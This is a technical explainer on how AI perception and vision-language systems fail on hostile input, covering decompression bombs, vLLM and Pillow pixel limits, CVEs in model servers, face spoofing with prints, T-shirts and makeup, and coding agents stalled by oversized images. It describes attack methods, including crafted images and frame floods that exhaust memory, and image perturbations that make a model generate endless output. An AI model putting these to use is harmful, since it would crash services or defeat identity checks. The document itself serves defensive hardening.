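# Input-Handling Failures in AI Perception Systems: Oversized Images, Lidar Interference and Biometric Spoofing

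## How data reaches a perception model and what can be checked on the way

A perception system is software that turns images, sensor signals or biometric samples into decisions. Border gates use such systems to recognise faces, and self-driving cars use them to find obstacles. The central component is a trained model, usually a neural network, and much of the research on reliability concerns this model's mistakes.

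Data goes through capture, transfer, decoding and preprocessing before it reaches the model. These stages and the model form the input path, which ends in a decision. A failure can begin at any stage if the system accepts data that it should have limited, discarded or checked further. For example, an image can exhaust a server's memory during decompression, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can record another lidar's pulses, and a printed photo can pass for a real face.

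### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose someone uploads a photo from their phone to prove their identity to a bank. The phone compresses the photo into a file of perhaps three megabytes, and a decoder on a server expands that file into a grid of pixels. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with one byte per pixel each for red, green and blue, then occupies 36 megabytes. This decoded size depends on the dimensions of the image rather than the size of the file.

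Preprocessing comes next. Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), in *Deeply Vulnerable*, describe the usual procedure for face recognition. Software locates the face, rotates and scales the image until the line between the eyes is level and has a set length, and cuts out a picture of fixed size. The model converts that picture into a template, a list of numbers (128 of them for FaceNet, one of the networks in their study). The system then compares the new template A with the template B that it stored when the person enrolled, using the cosine similarity

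cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the person.

A lidar scan follows the same path. The unit sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. Because the light covers the distance twice, the range is r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t the delay; an echo after 667 nanoseconds puts the object 100 metres away. The unit sends its measurements to a computer in network packets, arranged in columns. *Lidar Data*, from the manufacturer Ouster, describes a format in which each column has a timestamp in nanoseconds, an index giving its place in the scan, and a status bit marking it as valid or invalid. To decode the measurements, the computer combines each range with the column index and the number of columns in a full scan to obtain x, y and z coordinates,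 as Ouster's *Sensor Data* explains. Preprocessing removes or groups some of the points, a model searches the rest for cars and pedestrians, and the driving software decides whether to brake.

Each stage offers something to check:

| Stage | Uploaded photo | Lidar scan |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Signs of a live person in front of the camera | Signs that an echo belongs to the unit's own pulse |
| Transfer | File size, identity of the sender | Missing, late or repeated columns |
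| Decoding | Stated width and height, agreement between header and contents | Status bit, warnings of overheating, plausible ranges |
| Preprocessing | Number and position of faces | Share of points that survive filtering |
| Model | Time and memory per image | Time per scan |
| Decision | Response to a missing or doubtful result | Agreement with other sensors |

Where a check runs matters as much as what it checks. An app can shrink a photo before uploading it, but an attacker can write a program that skips this step. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in the US non-profit's public catalogue of software weaknesses, therefore advises developers to repeat on the server every check that the user's device performs. A check can also run too late. The networking library libsoup limited the decompressed size of a message but applied the limit only after decompressing the whole message, according to a July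 2026 record in GCVE's *CWE-409* listing, part of a public vulnerability database. An attacker could exhaust the memory before the check ran.

Connecting the camera directly to the computer prevents strangers from sending files. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, judged that this lowers the risk of malformed input without eliminating it. An attacker may still compromise the sensor or, if the sensor sends data to a cloud server, work out the protocol and send data to the server without using the sensor.

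### Cost, origin and presence

Oversized images, lidar interference and biometric spoofing call for different checks. An image has to be small enough for the system's memory and computing power, a lidar echo has to come from light the sensor itself emitted, and a face or fingerprint has to belong to a live person in front of the sensor.

Input that passes one of these checks can still fail the others. A camera that photographs a printed face at 1,280 by 720 pixels produces under three megabytes of pixel data in an ordinary format, so a size limit will not stop it. Another lidar's pulse can create a ghost point, a point where there is no object, in a packet whose timestamp, column index and status bit are all valid. A genuine photo of a real customer can also be too large for the server.

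The questions also call for different evidence. An image file's header contains its width and height, so software can estimate how much processing the image will need before starting that work. Where a signal came from and whether a person is present are physical facts that the system has to infer from traces in the signal, and those inferences are sometimes wrong.

### Why an accurate model does not replace a missing check

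Input validation means checking data against stated limits or expectations before a later stage relies on it. MITRE uses the term only for checking whether an input is already safe, and treats changing an input to make it safe as a separate technique. Under this definition, a server that refuses photos above 20 megapixels is validating its input, but one that shrinks them is not. A server that shrinks photos usually decodes them in full first, so it may already have used the memory and processing time that a limit would have saved.

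A model is robust if its answers stay correct when the input varies, whether through poor light, an unusual pose or small changes made by an attacker. Robustness doesn't help when a server runs out of memory before the model starts. In biometrics, it can even help an attacker. A good face recogniser ignores differences in lighting, colour and sharpness between two pictures of the same person, but these differences also help distinguish a real face from a photo of one.

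Mohammadi and colleagues tested five face recognition systems, three of them neural networks, against presentation attacks (attempts to deceive the sensor with an artefact, such as a photo on a screen). The networks accepted more than 90% of the attacks, and often more than 98%. The study's explanation is that the networks compensate for the variation between genuine and fake samples and give both similar scores. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) likewise says that most systems without a dedicated check are fooled by simple attacks "that a regular person would detect easily".

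*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) used 1,608 recordings of people wearing shirts with a face printed on the chest. Standard face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of cases. In earlier tests with these shirts, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of the attacks when the attacker knew the reference picture. Ibsen and colleagues also reviewed older experiments and note that systems with better recognition tend to be easier to attack. One older method resisted attacks better than its rivals, but it also rejected many genuine users.

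Their remedy does not change the recogniser. It compares the height of the lowest face in the frame with the top of the person's body, because a face on a shirt sits well below the top of the head. On their data, which included 152 genuine presentations by 19 people, this comparison separated attacks from genuine users without error, whereas the best of five earlier detection methods had an error rate of about 12.5%. The comparison needs the full frame, because cropping to the face during preprocessing discards its position, which no improvement to the model can recover. The data came from one room with a plain white wall, and the method assumes a single person in view, as in the closed booth of a border gate. Detecting a printed face that the attacker holds in front of their own would require other checks.

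### What happens when a check fails

The most visible outcome is a crash or a stall. In 2026, a single 1-by-1-pixel image could shut down vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, when it served models built on Idefics3, a design that takes images as well as text. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* explains that the image produced an array of numbers whose dimensions did not match what the next step required, and the program did not handle the error. A maximum size would not have prevented this, so both the minimum and maximum need to match what later stages can handle. Years earlier, OpenCV, a common image-processing library, had added a check that width and height are above zero and below a maximum. Xiao and colleagues reproduce this check, which a 1-by-1 image passes.

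A stall can be harder to notice than a crash. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first piece of output and then halted their requests entirely, while the server kept running and reported no error. Every part of that request was valid, so checks on single inputs cannot catch such a fault. A server also needs limits on how much one user's requests can slow or block another's.

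The second possible outcome is wrong output with no error. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues (2017) found JPEG images that OpenCV rendered only in part, which led to inconsistent classification because the model received a picture that differed from the one in the file. Xiao and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenCV's BMP reader that let data from a file be written outside the memory set aside for it, potentially over the classification result. Operators who watch only for crashes will miss many bugs, since Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 35% of the bugs in such serving software caused symptoms other than a crash.

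Biometric systems can also fail by accepting the wrong person. The software runs normally, the score exceeds the threshold and the gate opens. The log records a successful verification, so the operator may learn of the error only from its consequences.

### The price of strictness

Any check with a threshold can let bad data through or reject good data. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) shows the trade-off between these errors at four thresholds of a face recognition system. The attackers wore makeup to look like someone else. The first column gives the share of ordinary strangers, who weren't trying to look like anyone else, that the system accepted at each threshold.

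| Strangers accepted | Makeup attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 0.001% | 0% | 6.3% |

The first two steps towards strictness reject almost no additional genuine users. The last one stops the remaining 2% of attacks but raises rejections of genuine users from about 8 to 627 in 10,000. Some attacks scored as high as 0.837 and some genuine attempts as low as 0.021, so no threshold could have separated the two groups completely. How strict the threshold should be depends on the application. A bank may send a rejected customer to a clerk, but people whose phones reject them one time in sixteen will soon switch the feature off.

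A limit on image size involves a simpler choice because an image either exceeds it or does not. The limit may reject legitimately large images, such as microscope scans, but their owners can ask for a higher one if the server has enough memory.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check may also produce no result because it crashed, ran out of time or found nothing to examine. A system fails open if it then carries on as if the check had passed, and fails closed if it does not proceed.

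Door locks can fail open or fail closed. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, a guide for people who specify building hardware, describes stairwell door locks that fail open, releasing when the power goes off so that people escaping a fire can leave the stairs on another floor. Most electric locks on entrances fail closed. They stay locked from the outside during a power cut so that a blackout doesn't let everyone into the building, but people inside can still leave. The door trade calls locks that fail open "fail safe", while MITRE's *CWE-636* uses "failing safe" for the opposite of failing open. MITRE traces failing open in software to a wish to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support.

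A single line of code can determine whether a system fails open or closed. The T-shirt check of Ibsen and colleagues returns an empty result when it finds no face or no person in the frame. If the surrounding program rejects only results above the threshold, an empty one may let the person through. Failing closed is simple for a photo upload, because the server refuses the file and the user tries again. It is harder to say what failing closed means for a moving car, since discarding a doubtful lidar point may delete a real obstacle and stopping abruptly on a motorway is also dangerous.

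### How security advisories classify these flaws

Public advisories identify individual flaws by CVE number and usually assign each one to a class in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Three classes matter most for input handling.

CWE-20, improper input validation, covers products that fail to check whether an input has the properties they need to process it safely. These properties include size, type, agreement between data and header, and authenticity of the source. MITRE marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI software but discourages using it to label specific vulnerabilities, because reporters have applied it too loosely. CWE-409 and CWE-770 are more precise. CWE-409 covers compressed input that expands to a very large output. Its standard example is the decompression bomb, a small file made to do this. The GCVE database lists 297 vulnerabilities in this class. In one from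 September 2026, a logged-in user of the Mattermost messaging server could exhaust its memory by uploading a crafted profile picture. CWE-770 covers products that allocate memory or other resources for a user without a limit on size or number. A missing input check can lead to this weakness, and MITRE advises stating minimum and maximum expectations in advance and failing closed when resources run out.

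Existing weakness classes seem to cover such faults in AI software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components and found no code-level weakness specific to these systems. CWE-770 was among the ten most frequent classes, with 12 cases, compared with 24 for code injection. Neither CWE-20 nor CWE-409 was in the top ten.

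Such counts are a rough guide at best. Red Hat describes the weakness behind the 1 by 1 pixel crash as allocation without limits, although mismatched dimensions caused the crash, so a search for validation errors could miss it. The classes also fit problems of resource use far better than questions about where a signal came from or whether a real person is present. A camera that records a printed face has worked as its maker intended, so there may be no faulty code for an advisory to describe.

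## Checking an image's size before decoding it

An image's decoded size follows from its dimensions, whatever the size of the file:

decoded size = width × height × bytes per pixel.

Compression saves space by storing repeated data compactly, so repetitive images shrink the most. PNG compression can shrink long runs of identical bytes about a thousandfold, so a file of about three megabytes, no larger than a phone photo, can hold a single-colour image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels. Once decoded at 4 bytes per pixel, those 900 million pixels occupy 3.6 GB of memory.

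Three colours need only 3 bytes per pixel, but many programs, including the widely used Python image library Pillow, set aside a fourth for transparency or to keep the pixels aligned in memory. Pillow's *Limits* gives 2^29 pixels as the maximum width of a colour image under its 2 GB (2^31 bytes) cap on a single allocation, which works out at 4 bytes per pixel. An estimate based on 3 bytes would be a quarter too low.

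A server that decodes every uploaded image without checking its size lets the sender control how much memory it uses. Turms, an open-source messaging system, had this problem in its module for AI services such as text recognition. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-66909* (2025), the module passed images to OpenCV's loading function without checking their dimensions or pixel count. A small PNG could expand to gigabytes and crash the service, and the attacker needed no account if the operator had made text recognition public. The record lists a proof of concept but no known attacks.

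### The checks in order

A server can refuse an oversized image cheaply if it does the following in order:

1. Count the bytes during the download and stop at a limit.
2. Read the width and height from the header.
3. Refuse the image if their product is too large, before allocating memory for the pixels.
4. Limit the number of frames.
5. Decode in a separate process with a memory limit.

The model server vLLM can fetch an image from a web address in a user's request. vLLM's *Security* gives a default limit of 256 MB for such a file, and the server stops an oversized download before the whole file is in memory. Text Generation Inference, a model server from the AI company Hugging Face, had no such limit in version 3.3.6. While validating a prompt, it downloaded each linked image in full and copied it before decoding. *CVE-2026-0599 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability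 Database, notes that this happened even when the server later rejected the request as too long. By then the request had already used the memory and bandwidth. Version 3.3.7 fixed the flaw.

vLLM itself made a similar mistake with audio. Its documentation promised to reject audio files above 25 MB, but two upload routes read the whole file into memory before comparing its size with the limit. OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 as affected. The advisory suggests checking the stated size first, where it is reliable, and then reading at most one byte more than the limit. If the extra byte arrives, the file is too large, and the server does not need to know by how much.

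Reading an image's dimensions takes very little data. A PNG file contains them in its first 24 bytes, while in a JPEG they may come after some kilobytes of metadata. vLLM's published code opens the image, multiplies width by height, compares the product with the limit and only then loads the pixels. The server also needs to know the file's format. Pillow identifies the format from the file's first bytes and ignores its name, so a file called "safe.png" may be a TIFF and start a different decoder. Pillow's *Security* therefore recommends a list of accepted formats, as short as the application allows.

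Width and height describe a single frame, but animated GIFs, WebP files and videos can contain thousands. A program that keeps every decoded frame in memory must multiply the size of one frame by the number of frames to calculate how much memory it needs. A limit on the total pixels across all frames is therefore useful, in addition to a limit on the number of frames.

Decoding in a separate process protects the server from files that the earlier checks miss. If decoding needs more memory than expected, the operating system ends that process, and the server rejects the file and keeps running. Pillow's developers put isolation first among their ten recommendations. They also advise a time limit, because an image within the pixel limit can still keep a processor busy during high-quality resizing.

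Isolation also helps when the decoder itself has a flaw. Most image decoders are written in C or C++, which do not reliably stop a program from writing outside its allocated memory. A malformed image can exploit such an error to take control of the program, even if the image is small enough to pass every size check. NVD's entry for CVE-2026-22778 describes how an attacker could run their own code on a vLLM server by combining a decoder error of this kind with a memory address revealed in a vLLM error message. vLLM fixed the address leak in version 0.14.1. Installing updates promptly removes known flaws of this kind, and isolation limits what an attacker can reach through unknown ones.

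### Where the limit of 178,956,970 pixels comes from

Pillow's developers started from a memory budget of a quarter of a gigabyte and assumed 3 bytes per pixel. A copy of the source code kept by GeneNetwork, a genetics project, shows the calculation:

1,024³ ÷ 4 ÷ 3 = 89,478,485 pixels (rounded down).

Above this number of pixels, Pillow issues a warning, which by default does not stop the program. Above twice the number, 178,956,970 pixels, it raises an error instead of opening the image. vLLM uses the same higher limit by default. Its estimate of the memory needed for a colour image of that size is about 680 MB, assuming 4 bytes per pixel and 1,024² bytes per megabyte, or 716 MB in decimal units. An image just below the error threshold can therefore take up almost three times Pillow's original memory limit.

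| Image | Pixels | At 3 bytes | At 4 bytes | As 32-bit floats (12 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photo | 12,000,000 | 36 MB | 48 MB | 144 MB |
| Pillow's warning threshold | 89,478,485 | 268 MB | 358 MB | 1.07 GB |
| Pillow's error threshold, vLLM's limit | 178,956,970 | 537 MB | 716 MB | 2.15 GB |
| 30,000 × 30,000 | 900,000,000 | 2.7 GB | 3.6 GB | 10.8 GB |

Pillow's developers advise programmers to treat the warning as an error, which halves the effective limit, and never to switch the limit off in production.

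Pillow checks an image's pixel count against its own limit as soon as a program opens the file, and vLLM opens the file before checking the count against vLLM's limit. An operator who raises only vLLM's limit will therefore probably still get an error from Pillow. Setting vLLM's limit to 0 turns it off, but Pillow's limit stays in place unless other code has changed it.

### Why a limit per image does not protect a server

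If forty users each send an image at the limit, all the images pass the check, but holding them in memory once decoded takes 40 × 178,956,970 × 4 bytes, or about 29 GB. Neural networks often take their input as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which use 4 bytes for each of the three colours. If the software converts the images at full size, the converted versions take another 86 GB, for a total of about 115 GB while both versions are in memory. Shrinking each image before converting it avoids most of this increase.

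A single request can also contain many images. Hugging Face's *Optimize multimodal deployments with vLLM* gives a default maximum of 999 images per request. Decoding that many images, each at the pixel limit, would take about 715 GB of memory. A limit on visual tokens, the units in which a vision-language model processes images, may reject such a request, but it doesn't reduce the memory used for decoding if the server applies it afterward.

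It is safer to derive the limit from the memory available. If M is the memory set aside for images, n the number of images the server handles at once and b the peak number of bytes per pixel, the limit is

P = M / (n × b).

Suppose a server has 8 GB for images, handles 40 at once and keeps both the decoded image and its floating-point version in memory, so that b = 4 + 12 = 16. Then P is 12.5 million pixels, barely enough for the phone photo. If the server decodes only four images at a time and makes the others wait, P rises to 125 million. Alternatively, the server can keep a running total of the pixels in memory and make a new image wait if it would push the total over the budget, so that the same memory can hold one large image or many small ones.

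Programs often make temporary copies, so b is easy to underestimate. Measuring peak memory with an image at the limit is better than relying on the formula alone.

### Limits that did not cover every path

A limit works only if every route to the decoder enforces it. By default, vLLM took at most 32 frames from an ordinary video file, but it also accepted a video as a list of separate JPEG images in the text of a request, without any limit on their number. Corgea's *vLLM*, a security company's copy of the project's advisory, calculates that 5,000 frames of 640 by 480 pixels need 4.6 GB, at 0.92 MB each. The program then made another copy of them all. Each frame has only about 307,000 pixels, so no sensible limit per image would have stopped the request.

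The advisory also gives the compressed size of all 5,000 frames as about 100 KB. That cannot be right, because it leaves 20 bytes per frame, too few for even a JPEG header. A real request would be considerably larger, though still much smaller than the decoded frames.

This flaw appears to have two CVE numbers. The advisory for CVE-2026-34755 and the record for CVE-2026-5497 describe the same function and link to the same fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-34755 Detail* (2026), published in April, lists the affected versions as 0.7.0 up to but not including 0.19.0. MITRE's June record for CVE-2026-5497, *Unbounded Frame Count in video/jpeg Base64 Data URL Processing* (2026), gives "0.8.0 and later" in its description, but its structured data ends the range before 0.19.0. Operators should therefore treat everything from 0.7.0 to 0.18.1 as affected and 0.19.0 as the first fixed version. The June description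 alone might suggest that current versions are still vulnerable, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026), which starts the range at 0.8.0, would lead users of 0.7 to think they are safe.

The severity scores differ too. OSV's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) gives a score of 6.5 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker needs some access rights, while the June record gives 7.5 on the assumption that the attacker needs none. Which score is more accurate depends on whether a server requires users to log in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* lists no workaround that meets the company's criteria, so operators have to upgrade.

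Audio files can also grow greatly when decoded. vLLM accepted audio files of up to 25 MB but did not limit the decoded audio. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-54233, describes a 25 MB file containing about 8.7 hours of heavily compressed audio. It decoded to about 5.7 GB, 232 times the file size, and memory use peaked at 14.9 GB because the program then joined the decoded pieces into a second copy. (The advisory's summary gives 14.9 GB as the decoded size, but its detailed account shows that this was peak memory.) vLLM applied its setting of 30 seconds per clip only after decoding the whole file. OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) lists 0.23.1rc0 as the first fixed version.

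vLLM now limits decoded audio to 600 seconds and, separately, to 256 MB. The second limit is necessary because a program calculates the duration by dividing the number of samples by the sampling rate in the header. A false, very high rate makes a long recording look short, but it does not reduce the memory that the samples occupy.

Even uncompressed data can expand. Users of vLLM can send an embedding, an array of numbers that a model has already computed from an image, instead of the image. If the array is mostly zeros, they can send a list of its nonzero values and its dimensions. A few hundred bytes in this form can expand to hundreds of gigabytes when the program fills in the zeros, so vLLM now checks the stated dimensions first and allows at most 2 GB. An earlier version of vLLM's *Security* listed only the limits on pixels, audio file size and audio duration. Pillow had gaps too, and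 its *12.3.0* release notes record new decompression checks for fonts, GD images and compressed data in PDF files.

Programmers can reduce the risk of such gaps by enforcing each limit in one function that every route calls. The advisory on vLLM's audio uploads recommends this for the two upload routes, along with tests that check that the server refuses an oversized file before reading all of it.

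### Large images that users need

Some legitimate images exceed these limits. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply images of 10,980 by 10,980 pixels, or 121 million pixels. These trigger Pillow's warning, and a server that follows the advice to treat warnings as errors will reject them. Pathologists scan tissue samples at about 0.25 micrometres per pixel, so a sample of 20 by 15 millimetres produces an image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, which would need 19 GB of memory to decode.

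In *PIL.Image.DecompressionBombError*, a discussion on the forum of the drone-mapping software OpenDroneMap, a user could not process a survey image of 450 million pixels. The user could not shrink the image because the camera parameters needed to calculate the terrain model would no longer have applied. The error occurred in a function that opens the file to read its dimensions. Pillow's check therefore also blocks programs that only need to read the header, which takes very little memory.

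One participant in the discussion suggested setting Pillow's limit to "None", which switches it off. Another preferred a cap of about 500 million pixels to keep some protection. With Pillow's limit set to that value, images of up to about a billion pixels, or 4 GB, would still be accepted, because Pillow refuses only images above twice the setting. A setting of 225 million would have been enough for the survey image.

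Switching the limit off is tempting because it always works. In a 2018 exchange about img2pdf, a program that turns images into PDF files, a user first tried to raise the limit to 350 million pixels. The attempt failed because the script had not loaded the part of Pillow that contains the setting. The user then added the missing line, set the limit to "None" and reported success, although a number would also have worked. Removing the limit does little harm on a personal computer where people convert their own scans. On a server, the setting applies to every image the process opens, including uploads from strangers. Operators who need to handle large images can use a separate process with a higher limit and open that process only to users they know.

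Tiled reading is usually better, because the program doesn't have to hold the whole image in memory. Formats such as TIFF can store an image as separately compressed tiles, and a program can decode only the ones it needs. Decoding a whole image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels takes 3.6 GB of memory at 4 bytes per pixel. If the image is stored as 3,481 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, a program that processes them one at a time needs only about 1 MB for decoded pixels.

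Processing an image in sections takes some extra work. An object that lies across the edge of a section may be unrecognisable in either half, so programs often let neighbouring sections overlap. With an overlap of 64 pixels, the same image needs 4,489 sections, 29% more than without overlap. A model that has to process the whole scene at once also needs a reduced copy of the image, which many tiled files include.

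Tiled reading still needs limits. An attacker can declare a single tile as large as the whole picture in the header, so the program has to apply the decoded-size formula to the tile as well. Total computing time still grows with the image, so the program also needs a limit on the number of tiles per request. Ordinary PNG files have no tiles, and a program has to decode them from the top. It can do this row by row, using about 120 KB for each row of 30,000 pixels, and save the result as a tiled file for later use.

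## Limiting the computation one image can cause in a vision-language model

An image within the decoded-size limit can still require a lot of computation if it is passed to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model does far more computation per pixel than a decoder. A large image gives it more input to process, and even an image of ordinary size can cause it to generate a very long answer. A server can calculate how much computation the input will need before the model starts, but it can measure the computation used for the answer only as the model generates it.

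### How pixels become visual tokens

The model divides an image into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, a visual token. From then on it processes visual tokens much as it processes the tokens that represent words. With patches of p by p pixels,

visual tokens = ⌈width / p⌉ × ⌈height / p⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, because a partly filled patch counts in full. Doubling both sides of an image therefore quadruples the number of tokens. The rounding matters for unusual shapes. A strip of 65,535 by 1 pixels contains no more pixels than 64 full patches of 32 by 32, but it needs 2,048 patches. A server that estimates tokens by dividing the pixel count by the patch area would be wrong by a factor of 32.

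Each token takes up memory because the model stores intermediate results for it in every layer and reuses them for each new word of the answer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. One token then takes 131 KB, and an image of 11,750 tokens takes 1.54 GB until the answer is complete.

Additional tokens also increase processing time. In the standard design, each layer compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. An image of 11,750 tokens needs 22 times as many comparisons as one of 2,500. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to the number of tokens, so the total time rises by a smaller factor.

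### One photo under two sets of rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how they count visual tokens for their GPT and Claude models. In October 2026, OpenAI used patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its newer models and billed 1.2 tokens per patch. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels. If the image then needs more than 30,000 patches, OpenAI rejects the request. This limit is about 31 million pixels, or about a sixth of vLLM's default limit. Developers can also set the level of detail to "high", which shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches, or "low", which makes it fit within 512 by 512 pixels.

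According to Anthropic's *Vision*, each patch of 28 by 28 pixels counts as one token. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards process images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and up to 4,784 tokens. For older models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Anthropic shrinks images that exceed either limit and rejects those above 8,000 pixels on a side.

The 4,000 by 3,000 pixel phone photo needs 125 × 94 = 11,750 patches on GPT-6 Astra, since 3,000 / 32 is 93.75 and rounds up to 94. OpenAI bills 11,750 × 1.2 = 14,100 tokens for it.

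| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Patches | Billed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 11,750 | 14,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | reduced to fit | at most 2,500 | at most 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 384 | 192 | 231 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 | 4,740 |
| Older Claude models | about 1,270 × 952 | 1,564 | 1,564 |

Prices per token differ between models, so the last column cannot be used to compare costs across companies. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a thousand such photos cost about $19.

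The default can change from one model to the next. GPT-5.4 defaults to "high", so a developer who relies on the default and switches to GPT-6 Astra will pay for 14,100 tokens per photo instead of at most 3,000. The names of the settings are also unreliable. On GPT-5.4, "low" allows up to 6,144 patches, and the photo would need 3,072, more than at "high". It is safer to calculate the token count for the largest image an application accepts and to repeat the calculation whenever the model changes.

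These limits apply to single images. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request and Anthropic up to 600 for most models. At 4,784 tokens each, 600 images come to 2.9 million tokens. A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, will stop some of these requests, but a request that just fits still takes a great deal of computation. An operator who lets strangers upload images therefore needs a combined limit for all the images in a request, as with decoded memory.

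### When to resize and when to reject

Resizing lets the user carry on without noticing the limit, but it discards detail. A letter 20 pixels high in the photo is 11 pixels high after Anthropic's resizing and about 9 after OpenAI's at the "high" detail setting. Small print may become illegible, but the model may still give a plausible answer.

Resizing also changes positions in the image. Claude gives coordinates in the resized image, so it would place the centre of the photo at about (1,106, 830) instead of (2,000, 1,500). If a program used these coordinates on the original, it would miss by almost 900 pixels horizontally. The program has to multiply both coordinates by 4,000 / 2,212, or about 1.81, first.

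Such errors are easy to overlook because an image can exceed the token limit even when both sides are within the edge limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* calls this the most common cause of misplaced coordinates. Its example is an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are shorter than 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the older Claude models receive it at 924 by 1,307 pixels.

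Rejecting an image avoids these silent errors but interrupts the work, though only briefly if the error message includes what the program needs to correct the image. Developers can mark an image so that Anthropic, instead of shrinking it, returns an error with the largest dimensions that would fit. The program can then resize the image, record the scale and try again. If developers later switch to a model with lower limits, marked images that are too large for it will also return an error, whereas shrinking them would shift every coordinate without warning. Anthropic always rejects oversized screenshots from its tools for operating a computer, because a misplaced coordinate would cause a click in the wrong place.

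Resizing an image is better than rejecting it when the general content is enough, as for a caption or a product category. Rejection is better when the answer depends on fine print, measurements or exact positions and a program or person can supply a better image. For a large document, cropping to the relevant part or sending it in sections keeps the text legible, though several sections together may use more tokens than one reduced page. A service that resizes should return the new dimensions with the answer. It must still check the decoded size before resizing and allow for images whose visible content changes when they shrink.

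### Conversations that one image made unusable

Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes and tests software, often using screenshots. Each time the user or a tool adds a message, the agent resends the entire conversation to the model, including earlier images. If one of these images is too large, the service rejects the whole request, and it will reject the next request for the same reason.

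A user of the code editor Cursor described the result in *Stuck on max image error*. After getting an error about an image above 2,000 pixels, the user tried sending a smaller image, then a message without any image, then copying the chat from a point before the error. Every attempt produced the same error. Someone on the forum suggested exporting the chat and pasting a summary into a new one.

An image can also make a request fail long after it was added to the conversation. Anthropic accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels on a side, but a stricter limit applies to every image in a request that contains more than 20. Images from earlier turns count toward the 20, as do screenshots that tools return to the model. A screenshot 3,500 pixels wide may be accepted while the conversation contains 20 images, but the request fails when a twenty-first is added, even if the new image is tiny.

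Users may not know how many images they have sent. In *Anthropic API error*, a user of the programming service Replit concluded that the agent was resending a screenshot for every earlier message, which came to more than 100 images after about 50 exchanges. A reply in another Cursor thread, *Too Many Images of Documents?*, gave a similar explanation to someone who remembered adding only "a few images".

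The stricter limit was 2,000 pixels in Anthropic's 2025 documentation and in the May 2026 version of the company's *Error reference* for its coding agent, Claude Code. It is now 3,000 pixels, according to the current image guide and the company's November 2026 list of Claude Code errors. Programs written for the old limit still work, but they shrink some images more than they need to.

One remedy is to resize images before they enter the conversation. Zeyliger, in *shelley*, published such a fix for the Shelley coding agent after a single image made a conversation impossible to continue. The agent's two browser tools, which take screenshots and read image files, now shrink anything above 2,000 pixels and add a note that the image was resized. The note does not include the scale, which a model would need to convert coordinates. The resizing function also decodes the whole image before checking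 its dimensions, so files from untrusted sources need a header check first.

For the newer Claude models, 2,576 pixels is a better target than either version of the limit. Anthropic shrinks larger images to that length or less anyway, so an agent that shrinks them first loses no detail the model would have received. This also keeps the images below 3,000 pixels, however many the conversation contains. Under the old limit of 2,000 pixels, long conversations lost some resolution the model could have used.

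The other remedy is to remove an image that the service has refused. In May 2026, Claude Code kept such an image in the history, and every later message failed until the user went back to a point before the turn that added it. Current versions remove the image automatically. In long conversations with many images, however, versions before 2.1.299 could remove the newest images and keep the oversized one, so the error returned on every turn and the model never received the new images. The error message in the Replit case included the position of the refused image, which an agent can use to find the image and remove it. Without the position, the agent has to measure every image in the history.

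Limits on the total size of a request can cause the same problem. Before version 2.1.212, Claude Code conversations that had accumulated enough images failed on every turn because the request was too large. Claude Code now removes the images and documents and tries again.

In all these cases the service was right to reject the request, and the problem came from keeping the rejected input. An agent should add an image to the permanent history only after the service has accepted it, and its developers should test a conversation with more than 20 images. Dropping old screenshots also saves money, since 100 screenshots at 4,784 tokens each add 478,400 tokens to every request. However, the model can no longer compare new screenshots with the deleted ones, so an agent might keep a smaller copy or a short description of each.

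### Images of normal size that lengthen the answer

A limit on visual tokens does not limit the length of the answer. After processing the image and the question, a vision-language model generates one token at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a length cap. Each new token requires another pass through the model and adds to the stored intermediate results.

The pixels influence how probable the end marker is at each step. If that probability were a constant q, the average answer would be 1/q tokens long, and lowering q from 1% to 0.2% would lengthen it from 100 tokens to 500. In practice it varies from step to step, but an attacker can look for small changes to an image that keep the probability low or make the model repeat itself. These changes leave the image's file size, dimensions and format normal.

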